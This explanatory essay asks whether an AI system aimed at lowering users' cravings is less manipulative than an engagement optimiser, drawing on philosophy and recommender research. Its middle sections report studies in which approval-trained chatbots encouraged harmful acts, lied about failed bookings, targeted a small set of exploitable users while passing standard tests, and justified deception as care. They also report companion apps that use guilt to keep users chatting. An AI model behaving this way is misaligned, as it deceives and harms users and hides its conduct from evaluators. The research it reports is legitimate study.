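# Whether a good aim makes AI influence on people's desires less manipulative

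## The question, the terms and a paired example

Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that seems to misuse the target's psychology. Philosophers dispute its exact definition. Critics of social media often apply the word to engagement optimisation, which means choosing what to show or say to maximise measured use, such as time spent, clicks or return visits. Developers could use the same techniques to build a system that weakens people's cravings instead of strengthening them. Whether that use would be less manipulative, less wrong, both or neither is a question in moral philosophy, but research on persuasion, meditation apps and public attitudes is also relevant.

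### Two matched systems

Imagine two phone apps. Both send notifications at the hour when each user most often responds. Both display a streak, the number of days in a row the user has opened the app. Both rank articles, videos and exercises separately for each user, and both write emotional messages, such as "You've come a long way. Don't let yourself down tonight." In each app, a learning algorithm tries variations and keeps the ones that raise a score. In one app, the engagement system, the score is minutes of use, while in the other, the non-attachment system, it is the fall in craving that users report in a short weekly questionnaire.

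The engagement system resembles existing products. Amazon's early recommender suggested what customers with similar purchase histories had bought. Large platforms now infer preferences mainly from behaviour, and *Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual signals: dwell time, completion rate, shares and comments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), makes such a platform the first of eight test cases. Its AI learns what each user is likely to click on and builds a personal feed, and some users, including many teenagers, seem to become addicted. Another of his cases is a government that requires frightening pictures on cigarette packets to discourage smoking. Sunstein asks whether the feed and the pictures are manipulative.

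The non-attachment system is hypothetical, though parts of it exist. The philosopher Michael Klenk uses the meditation app Headspace as an example of a behavioural technology, meaning one designed to change behaviour or support such change. He separates the legitimacy of the behaviour an app supports from the legitimacy of its influence on users, and suggests that the latter may matter more. In the paired example, the techniques are the same and only the goal differs.

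A 2012 Facebook experiment had a similar structure. Sunstein recounts that the company's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive posts, and users who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative ones. The method was the same in both groups and only the direction differed. Sunstein attributes the alarm that followed to the obvious implication that a platform could probably make its users sadder or angrier, or happier and more forgiving.

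Neither app has intentions in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, discusses an algorithm like this and says it could end up using notifications and layouts that people would call manipulation if a human had picked them. Philosophers disagree about whether such software manipulates anyone, and some would blame careless designers. In the paired example, "aim" means the result the developers reward the system for and their reasons for choosing it. The developers of the non-attachment system sincerely want their users to suffer less. The example leaves open whether users know what the system is rewarded for and whether they signed up to crave less, because several disputes depend on those details.

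### Kinds of influence

Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and its purpose is not hidden. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add that the person changes her mind only if the evidence survives her own scrutiny. An app would persuade rationally if it showed a user how many hours she had spent shopping online last month and let her draw her own conclusion.

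Sunstein defines coercion as the threat or use of force. He stretches the word a little to cover an employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. Coercion is usually open, because a threat works only on someone who knows about it. Neither app coerces its users, because they can delete it and lose only a streak.

Much of the influence that is neither coercive nor rational is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. Reasons have failed and he will not use force. He can still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or warn her that her friends will disapprove. People could reasonably call each of these tactics manipulation, and the apps' message about letting oneself down resembles the guilt trip. Yet some influence of this kind seems innocent. An applicant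 who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer little evidence of what she is like on other days, but few would say that she manipulates him. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) group theories that try to draw the line by whether they focus on the outcome of the influence, the process, or a norm that it breaks.

A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that steers people without removing options or adding large costs. A cafeteria manager nudges by putting fruit at eye level, but not by banning crisps. A surgeon nudges when she says an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) use the term libertarian paternalism for the philosophy of nudging people towards better choices, "as judged by themselves". Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging from manipulation, while the interviewee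 in TU Delft's *Manipulation and the ethics of generative AI* calls it a form of manipulation.

### Wants, craving and non-attachment

Preference shaping means changing what a person wants, as opposed to helping her get what she already wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems cannot avoid some preference shaping, because people's wants form partly through the tools they use. They divide preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and values. These layers can conflict, as when a father wants to keep scrolling but also wants to be someone who reads to his children. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to want less.

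Societies already accept some deliberate shaping of desires. Kanwal and Tran mention moral education, which cultivates fairness and tolerance, and public health work that treats the desire to smoke as a legitimate target. Changing desires is therefore not enough to condemn the non-attachment system, and the engagement system may well change them too.

Craving (taṇhā, literally "thirst") is the Buddhist term for the clinging desire that gives rise to suffering. In the Buddha's first discourse (translated on Access to Insight, an online library of Buddhist texts), craving has three objects: sense pleasure, existence and non-existence. Suffering ends when a person gives up craving completely. A weekly questionnaire about urges to shop, snack or scroll would mainly measure the craving for sense pleasure, so the score in the example is a rough stand-in for the Buddhist goal. Non-attachment is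 freedom from clinging to pleasures, possessions and outcomes. It does not mean indifference to people. A mother who has it still loves and looks after her children.

### Whether it is manipulation, and whether it is wrong

In one of Sunstein's test cases, a father tries to persuade his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. He reminds the child that he did the raising for all those years, that it was not always fun, and that he may not live much longer. Whether he is manipulating the child depends on which influences count as manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question. If he is manipulating the child, the evaluation question is whether he does anything wrong, and why. Someone could find the father plainly manipulative and still see nothing wrong in what he does.

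For the two apps, it is important to separate whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong. If "manipulative" simply meant "wrongful", nobody could hold that the non-attachment system manipulates its users and is right to do so, because the definition would rule that out. Sunstein prefers to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards, and he thinks a manipulative act might be good, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious risk to her health. Jongepier and Klenk report two considerations from the philosopher Allen Wood that support the same approach. A politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation, instead of calling security, may earn applause. People also cite manipulation to explain what is wrong with social media, which would explain little if the word already meant "wrong".

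The answers still constrain each other. Someone who defines manipulation as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and who also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must condemn the applicant in the smart suit. Few philosophers accept such a conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and most look for a weaker sort of wrongness.

An act is pro tanto wrong if something always counts morally against it, though other reasons may outweigh it. An act is prima facie wrong if there is a presumption against it that circumstances can cancel, so that nothing counts against it any more. Suppose a host gets a drunken guest to hand over his car keys by making him feel guilty about his children. Nearly everyone would say the host did right. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, a plain request would still have been morally better, had it worked. If manipulation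 is only prima facie wrong, and the danger of drunk driving cancels the presumption, the host had no moral reason to prefer a plain request.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two ideas. In her view, the presumption that manipulation is wrong doesn't apply in some settings, such as trickery in games or a play that works on its audience's feelings. Where it does apply, manipulation is wrong, but other reasons can outweigh that wrongness.

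### An argument to test

With these terms in place, one can argue for a definite verdict on the two apps:

1. Whether an influence is manipulative depends only on how it works on the person.
2. The engagement system and the non-attachment system work on the person in the same way.
3. So the two systems are equally manipulative.
4. Manipulation always counts morally against an act.
5. So the good aim of the non-attachment system can outweigh that mark against it but cannot remove it.

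On this view, the non-attachment system manipulates people just as much as the engagement system, but it may still be the better one to build.

Joseph Raz also emphasised how an influence works. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals", which leaves out what the person ends up deciding or wanting. Akbulut and colleagues likewise distinguish process harm, which manipulation always causes because it subverts a person's own deliberation, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change is bad for her. They measured the two separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants, who either talked with a language model about public policy, finance or health or read information cards. How often the model used manipulative tactics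 did not consistently predict how much participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. The measure of change also included the effects of honest persuasion, so the result does not show that the tactics are harmless, but it does give a reason to judge tactics and effects separately.

The TU Delft interview supports the claim that manipulation always counts against an act. It discusses a case close to the non-attachment system, a health app that manipulates people into keeping to an exercise plan or eating better. The interviewee accepts that good effects can justify this but insists that it is "never morally neutral", and would want developers to look for other means first. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for thinking manipulation wrong. The Kantian ground is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist ground is that it replaces the choices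 of people who are likely to know their own situation best with the choices of outsiders who are likely to lack critical information. The welfarist ground can apply even when the outsiders mean well.

But each step is open to doubt. Some theories define manipulation partly by the influencer's intentions or by harm to the target, and on those theories two influences can work in the same way while only one is manipulation. The two apps may also come to work differently, because an algorithm that keeps whatever raises its score will keep different messages when the score is different. Even if both apps manipulate, they may do so to different degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts unwanted effects on the target among the features that bring an influence closer to clear cases of manipulation. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically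 bad, because so much of it merely eases social awkwardness. If he is right, an act of manipulation may sometimes involve no wrong for a good aim to outweigh. A good aim may also fail to outweigh the wrong of manipulation if pursuing it adds another wrong, as it might when an app changes desires that its users never asked anyone to change.

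## How an optimising system comes to change what users want

Whether the two apps keep working in the same way depends on what their learning algorithms find. The algorithms may find that people's tastes change, and that some tastes earn a higher score than others.

### Predict, act, observe, update

A recommender predicts how a user will respond to each item, shows her the most promising ones, records what she does, updates its predictions, and repeats the process. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes this loop on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For each request, the recommender narrows billions of videos to several million, scores those by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, and sends the best 10 to 20 to the phone. A chatbot can go through the same loop if its developers record which replies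 get a thumbs-up and retrain it on those replies.

What a person watches can also change her tastes. Someone who watches true-crime clips every night for a month may like them more by the end, in which case the system has altered the taste it measures. The algorithm doesn't have to model how tastes change for this to happen. If long sessions tend to follow a few weeks of true crime, an algorithm that maximises total viewing time will show more true crime, whether the clips revealed a taste or created one.

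Suppose a cookery video holds a user's attention for 5 minutes and a true-crime clip holds it for 4. A myopic recommender, which maximises only the next response, shows the cookery video. But if the first true-crime clip gives her a taste for the genre, each later clip might hold her attention for 7 minutes. Over five visits, she would then watch 25 minutes of cookery or 4 + (4 × 7) = 32 minutes of true crime. A recommender that maximises the five-visit total will start with true crime.

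Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, put this into symbols. Slightly simplified, the recommender looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ u₁·x₁ + u₂·x₂ + … + uₙ·xₙ ]

- π is the policy, the rule that turns the history of what a user has seen and chosen into the next list of items.
- xₜ is the item she picks at step t, written as a list of numbers that describe its features.
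- uₜ is her preferences at step t, a list of the same length that gives the value she puts on each feature.
- uₜ·xₜ is her engagement with the item. To get it, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. If she values comedy at 3 and news at 1, a clip that is half comedy and half news scores 2.
- E is the average over everything that chance affects, such as which item she happens to pick.
- n is the number of steps that count.

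The incentive to change her comes from u₂ and the later terms. Her preferences are part of an internal state, zₜ, which also includes her expectations about what the app will offer. Her next state, zₜ₊₁, depends on zₜ and on the list she has just seen. A policy can therefore raise the total by finding items that suit her preferences or by shifting her preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The formula includes no penalty for shifting them, so this incentive exists whether or not software can intend anything. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still score well, as long as she stayed engaged.

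### A simulation, and what followed it

Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and everyone started near the same point. In some regions of the circle, users chose more predictably and so were easier to engage. The study compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) to maximise engagement over time. The second got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, and moved users' tastes far from where they started, into one small region. The first moved them in the same direction, but less.

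To judge such changes without defining good preferences, the researchers proposed "safe shifts", meaning changes that designers trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate was no change. Another was the change users would undergo if the app showed them random items, the researchers' rough stand-in for having no recommender. The researchers then asked how much users would have valued the same items if their preferences had followed a safe path. Judged by users' original preferences, the long-run recommender's items were worth −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the myopic recommender's. Adding both safe-shift scores to the long-run recommender's training objective lowered engagement to 5.28 but raised the items' value by original preferences to 6.21.

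The simulation shows that the incentive can lead a system to change users' preferences, but not how often this happens. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing preferences would help the system achieve its objective, and they noted that nobody had measured how much manipulative preference change happened in practice.

Long-run rewards were already used outside simulations. Carroll and colleagues mention work led by YouTube, Meta and others in which reinforcement learning significantly improved the performance of real recommenders. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, for deeper sessions and for new uses beyond a person's established interests. In randomised comparisons these rewards improved engagement and retention, and Pinterest adopted them in several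 parts of its service. A user who suddenly starts saving pictures of kitchens may have discovered an interest she already had or acquired a new one, and either would raise measured engagement.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A system can learn to pressure people even without a long-run reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small chatbot that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user would approve. In another setting, it learned to claim that a booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

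The researchers then had only 2% of the simulated users give this exploitable kind of approval. The chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model. A non-attachment system could develop in the same way, sending calm explanations to most users and guilt-inducing messages to the few who respond most to guilt, which an average across all users would hide.

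Williams and colleagues trained mostly on conversations of only one or two turns. When they tried up to ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase, although they attributed this to unstable training. Their results are therefore evidence about gaming users' approval, not about changing users' preferences over months.

The researchers also had the chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, even when the reasoning included plans to deceive the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. Still, this chatbot was trained only to win approval, and it gave benevolent justifications for its tactics, so such justifications are poor evidence that a system's objective is benevolent.

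Real companion apps use emotional pressure too. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six of them. In 200 conversations with each app, a language model chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies to the goodbyes and judged 37.4% of those from five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer, while others hinted at something the user would miss. The researchers found no manipulation in the 200 replies from the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish.

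In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and could then leave or carry on. Those who got a plain goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average. Those who got a needy reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", stayed for 42 seconds. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, people stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people carried on, but enjoyment did not. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative farewell, about three quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

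The experiment shows that these messages work, at least for a minute or two, but the audit doesn't show where they came from. Optimisation could have produced them, but so could written instructions for a character or a model's imitation of clingy lovers in fiction. Flourish's record fits the idea that a different aim leads to different means, and De Freitas and colleagues read it that way. But Flourish had no premium add-ons to sell, so its makers had less to gain from keeping people online. A single app can't show whether a well-being goal made the difference or the lack of a sales motive was enough.

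Some researchers would respond by changing what chatbots learn from. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a position paper from Google, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that training on immediate ratings misses slow effects on skills, relationships and people's sense of control over their lives. They want training to account for long-term well-being. This would correct a real omission, since a student may give top marks to a chatbot that does all his homework. But once a person's later state counts towards the score, the system also has an incentive to change that state, and a well-being score doesn't distinguish acceptable ways of doing so from unacceptable ones.

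### The same choice under two rewards

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. The non-attachment system can either explain to a user how late-night shopping urges rise and fade, which lowers her craving by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or send an alert that makes her feel guilty, which lowers it by 0.05. The engagement system can either honestly recommend a video, which adds 2 minutes of use, or send an alarming alert, which adds 5 minutes.

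Each system picks the option with the highest value of

gain − k × m

where m is 1 for an alert that uses guilt or alarm and 0 for an honest message, and k is the penalty for using such an alert.

| | Honest message | Guilt or alarm | The honest message wins when k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attachment system | 0.02 less craving | 0.05 less craving | 0.03 |
| Engagement system | 2 more minutes | 5 more minutes | 3 minutes |

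With no penalty, both systems send the alert. Replacing minutes with craving changes the gain but leaves the penalty, k, at zero, so the developers have to add it separately.

Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, writes that the same persuasive techniques can "empower or exploit", depending on who controls the system, its goals and whether people meaningfully consent. The example is compatible with that, since the guilty shopper may well end up better off than the alarmed viewer. But the better goal did not steer the system away from using guilt.

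The result depends on the numbers. If the explanation lowered craving by 0.06, the non-attachment system would send it even without a penalty. Guilt might backfire, for instance if the user went shopping to cheer herself up. In those cases a good aim would lead to honest means only because honesty happened to work better.

### Why the penalty is hard to write

Someone has to decide which messages count as guilt or alarm. One user may have asked to be reminded, "You said you wanted to stop buying clothes at night. You've bought three things this week," while another who is ashamed of her spending reads the same message as an accusation. A filter that looks only at the text will treat both cases the same. True statements can also have the same effect as an alarming alert. An app could show a worried shopper one accurate story after another about families ruined by debt, and leave out how rare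 such cases are.

Training also tends to reinforce harmful behaviour that a filter misses. Williams and colleagues often reduced the harm by using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter had more trouble recognising this as harmful. Mixing in ordinary safety examples didn't solve the problem either, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

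Setting the size of the penalty is also difficult. A penalty of 0.02 is too small to stop the guilt-inducing alert. A penalty of 0.10 stops it, but if the filter sometimes mistakes frankness for pressure, the penalty also stops a blunt warning that the user would have welcomed and that would have lowered craving by 0.08. The developers have to decide how much extra craving to accept to avoid one manipulative message, and they can't work that out from the weekly questionnaire or the usage log.

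A penalty based on Carroll and colleagues' safe shifts would depend on how users' preferences change, not on how the system changes them. The non-attachment app is meant to change what people want. If the safe path is the one a user's cravings would have taken without the app, a strong penalty would count against the app whenever it succeeded, even through patient explanation. A guilt-inducing alert that left her cravings unchanged could go unpenalised. Developers could instead treat as safe any change that users want in themselves, but that still wouldn't specify which methods the app may use.

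### Whether the different aims lead to different behaviour

A defender of the non-attachment system can reply that the example covers a single message, while the two systems would diverge over months. Craving cannot fall below zero, so once a user no longer craves anything, influencing her further does nothing for the system's objective. Engagement is limited only by the hours in the day, so the engagement system would keep pushing for more.

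The arithmetic partly supports this. Let c₀ be a user's craving at the start and cₙ her craving after n weeks. If the score adds up the weekly reductions in craving, the intermediate values cancel and the total is c₀ − cₙ, which cannot exceed c₀. Total minutes, by contrast, keep growing for as long as she uses the app. If she starts with a craving of 0.60 and every message works as well as the first, weekly guilt-inducing alerts bring it to zero in 12 weeks and weekly explanations in 30. After week 30, both methods have the same score of 0.60. A system that plans far enough ahead and gets no credit for speed would therefore gain nothing by using guilt, and even a tiny penalty for guilt would make explanations the higher-scoring choice.

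That difference between the aims depends on how the developers score the system. If they judge it after 12 weeks, guilt has scored 0.60 and explanation 0.24. Learning algorithms also commonly give later rewards less weight, which favours the faster method. If the score counted only decreases in craving, the system could raise it by provoking a craving on Monday and calming it on Friday. Because the questionnaire records what people report, an alert that made users ashamed to admit their urges would also raise the score without reducing any craving.

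The difference disappears if the developers measure craving by app use. They might do this because many people skip questionnaires, while the app logs every minute of guided practice automatically. Suppose the team assumes that each minute of practice lowers craving by 0.001 and uses the total as the score. The policy that maximises this score is the same one that maximises minutes. The system also loses its end point, because a user who overcomes her cravings and deletes the app stops adding to the score, while one who practises every night without getting better adds to it indefinitely. The developers still sincerely want people to suffer less, but the system they built to encourage non-attachment now optimises for time spent meditating in the app.

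### Prompts to stop

Conversely, an engagement goal can produce advice that seems to encourage restraint. Most major platforms offer reminders to take a break, though users usually have to set them up. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2022) designed an algorithm that times break suggestions to maximise long-term engagement. They assume that good recommendations bring users back but that constant use wears out users' interest, which recovers during a break. Their equations come from ecology, where they describe how predators that eat too much of their prey end up starving.

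In their model, α is the rate at which a user's engagement fades by itself, and β is how strongly recommendations draw her back while her interest is high. If p is the share of her requests that the app answers with a suggested break, the value that maximises her long-run use is

p = 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that is negative.

For a user with α/β = 0.4, the best policy is to suggest a break at one request in five. According to the paper's formula, this raises her long-run rate of use by about 4%. A user with α/β = 0.5 or more gets no suggestions. In a test that combined real film ratings with simulated behaviour, a learned policy of suggesting breaks raised long-term engagement by 5.98% compared with a policy of no breaks.

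A break suggestion from this algorithm could look identical to one from the non-attachment system. Saig and Rosenfeld see long-term engagement and well-being as closely connected, and they may be right about a tired user who returns refreshed. But the two aims conflict for someone who would be happier using the app less overall. The algorithm suggests breaks only when it predicts they will increase long-run use, so she would get none. A long-run engagement goal can also discourage pushiness, since De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up an app. The engagement system might well use gentler methods, then, than a non-attachment system that has to show results in 12 weeks.

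A field experiment shows what can happen when a recommender that maximises engagement delivers a well-meant message. For a week in 2022, the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities kindly told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., its recommender raised the videos' scores for those users until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 users in the campaign with 100,000 other users.

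The campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app in those hours and 2.18% more overall, although only about 18% of them had received a reminder. Night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. According to the researchers, the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. When those users responded to the reminders, it learned more about their tastes and adjusted their feeds, and they went on seeing more games and anime and fewer videos about books. If so, the reminders revealed tastes that people already had. Viewing records can't fully rule out that tastes also changed, but either way the recommender used people's responses to bedtime reminders to learn what would keep them watching.

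## Influence that bypasses reasoning or stays hidden

The argument about the two apps assumed that whether an influence is manipulative depends only on how it works on the person. Two kinds of definition fit that assumption. In one, manipulation bypasses or damages a person's reasoning, and in the other it stays hidden from her. Writers on AI often combine them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says manipulation is often covert because it obscures the influencer's intentions or uses emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past scrutiny. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as covertly subverting or undermining someone's decision-making, and adds that current frameworks don't reliably distinguish it from beneficial support.

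An influence can bypass reasoning without being hidden. Some airlines play relaxing music while passengers board. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) point out in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that passengers relax without thinking about it, yet easily recognise what the music is for. An influence can also be hidden without bypassing reasoning. When a doctor quotes a death rate instead of a survival rate, the patient may think hard about her decision and never notice that the wording has steered her.

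### Three techniques in both apps

Suppose a woman who often buys clothes late at night tries both apps. Each uses three techniques on her:

- Autoplay is on by default. When one clip ends, the next one starts, which is another video in the engagement system and another guided exercise in the non-attachment system.
- Each app shows her the same photograph of mouldy coats on a rubbish tip. The non-attachment system shows it because users who see it report less desire to buy clothes. The engagement system shows it because shocked users keep scrolling.
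- Each app re-ranks her feed without telling her. The engagement system moves up the clips that hold her attention longest, and the non-attachment system moves down anything that features new clothes.

### Bypassing reason

On the strictest definition, manipulation produces behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation. The usual examples are hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal advertising. If a cinema flashed "Drink Coke" on screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and this made people buy Coke, that would be a clear case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such methods almost certainly work far less well than people imagine.

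This definition leaves out most of what people call manipulation. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about her plans, the guilt affects her partly because she thinks about what he has said. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a presidential candidate, Jones, who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he regularly quotes Scripture in his speeches. Gorin thinks Jones manipulates the people whose votes he wins this way. Yet the strategy works only if they reason about what they hear, inferring that Jones is like them and that this is a reason to support him.

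Under a looser definition, manipulation brings non-rational influences into a person's deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this version with Raz's remark that manipulation "perverts" the way a person decides. This definition covers guilt trips and charm, but also a lot of influence that seems innocent. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet works on the feelings of a smoker who already knows the risks, but it isn't obviously manipulative. Neither is asking a bully to imagine being bullied. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises a similar problem about testimony. People often believe what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, but ordinary testimony is unlikely to be manipulation.

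One solution is to count some emotions as part of reasoning. A smoker who feels afraid when he sees a diseased lung may be responding correctly to a real danger. But then anyone who defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason has to separate fair emotional appeals from manipulative ones, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer. The photograph of the coats raises the same difficulty. It might give the shopper a more vivid sense of what happens to unwanted clothes, or it might make her feel more disgust than the facts justify.

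### Damaging reason

Manipulation might also make a person's reasoning worse instead of bypassing it. In one of Gorin's examples, a man grudgingly agrees to go to a play with a friend who compulsively checks her stove. Halfway to the theatre, he sets off her worry about the stove. She turns back and they miss the play, as he intended. He interfered with her ability to act on her decision.

Other manipulators only exploit a flaw that is already there. In another of Gorin's examples, a doctor has decided not to give a 90-year-old patient an expensive treatment she insists on. To avoid hurting her, he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do. She decides it is too risky. Her own values supported going ahead, because she believes treatment is never futile, and only the wording led her to refuse.

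The philosopher Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational influence that makes the target's deliberation worse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This definition would exclude a cigarette warning that helps a smoker give proper weight to a risk he had been ignoring.

It would also exclude some well-meant influence that Gorin does count as manipulation. He imagines a severely depressed patient who can't bring herself to make a decision that fits her own considered judgement. Her doctor chooses wording that gets her to make it. The wording makes up for reasoning she can't do at that moment, so it improves her decision. Gorin still calls this manipulation, but he doesn't think that counts morally against what the doctor does, because the patient isn't responding properly to reasons and, from her own point of view, she has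 good reason to make the decision. If he is right, the argument about the two apps is wrong to assume that manipulation always counts against an act.

Gorin also describes manipulation that leaves reasoning undamaged. In his example, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about reducing greenhouse gas emissions but can't win by campaigning mainly on that. She adopts the most popular position on every other issue, whether or not she agrees with it, argues persuasively for these positions and wins. She then begins to carry out her environmental policies, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular positions might also be correct, in which case people who voted for her because of them had good reasons. He thinks she still acted manipulatively, because she chose her platform only for its effect on voters.

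In later work quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". One way to apply this is to ask whether the influencer would have used the same argument even if it had been a bad one, as Green would have, provided it won votes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Suppose a man has good reason to quit smoking because it is damaging his lungs. If his sister gets him to quit by falsely telling him that a woman he likes hates smokers, he does the right thing for the wrong reason.

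The reason someone changes their behavior may matter even if the change makes them healthier. Chipp-Miller and Davia (2026), in *Expressive Action, Meaning, and a New Threat to Deliberative Autonomy*, argue that many actions express something because of the reasons behind them, and that well-meaning interventions can take away opportunities for such actions. For example, a father might stop buying clothes to pay for his daughter's school trip. If an app has already removed clothes from his feed, he may save the same amount without giving anything up for her.

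Definitions that refer to reasons must specify which reasons count. The late-night shopper may have a financial reason not to buy a coat, a moral reason not to support its manufacturer, and a practical reason to buy it because winter is coming. An influence could help her respond to one of these reasons while distracting her from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such definitions are hard to evaluate until someone settles which reasons count.

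### Hidden influence

The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version of the hidden-influence view in 1981. He described manipulation as covert, meaning that the target doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave a more influential version in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which is influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A notice that a person could easily have read but didn't is therefore not hidden.

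As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this definition suits misdirection, deception and framing effects such as the doctor's choice between survival and death rates. It also gives a reason to think manipulation undermines autonomy. If people are autonomous only when they can reflect critically on what moves them, an influence they can't notice threatens their autonomy. Developers may also find hiddenness easier to work with than bypassed reasoning, which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* calls harder to operationalise.

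But much manipulation happens in the open. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone doesn't hide what he is doing, and nagging would hardly work if he did. The same is true of peer pressure and many guilt trips. The people targeted usually notice. If these tactics are manipulation, then manipulation doesn't have to be hidden.

A possible reply is that only the intention has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago speaks to Othello openly but pretends to be his friend while plotting to destroy him. *On the concept of political manipulation* (Whitfield, 2020) mentions a lobbying organisation that prints its marketing to look like a utility bill so that people will pay attention to it. The recipient sees the envelope but doesn't know why it was designed that way.

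In Whitfield's definition, a manipulator tries to get someone to want, intend or do something other than what he believes she wants or intends, using methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. This still doesn't fit the teenager, whose parents know exactly what he wants. Whitfield requires only that a manipulator could plausibly deny his intentions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that nagging and peer pressure require even that.

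### What the definitions imply about the two apps

The table applies each definition to the three techniques. "Both" means that both systems manipulate the shopper, and "neither" means that neither does.

| Manipulation is influence that... | Autoplay | Photograph of coats | Covert re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| works without any deliberation | Both, if she watches without deciding to | Neither | Neither |
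| works by non-rational means | Both | Both, if disgust is non-rational | Both |
| makes deliberation worse | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect |
| deliberately fails to track reasons | Both | Both | Both |
| makes people fall short of their reasons | Probably both | Engagement system, and perhaps the other | Probably both |
| is hidden | Neither | Neither | Both |
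| has a hidden intention | Depends on openness | Depends on openness | Depends on openness |

The shopper sees the next clip start, so autoplay isn't hidden. In this way, it's more like an office printer set to print on both sides of the page than a form that registers people as organ donors unless they object. Hansen and Jespersen distinguish between these two defaults because people notice when the printer's setting changes and can easily work out why, but few think about whether the form registers them.

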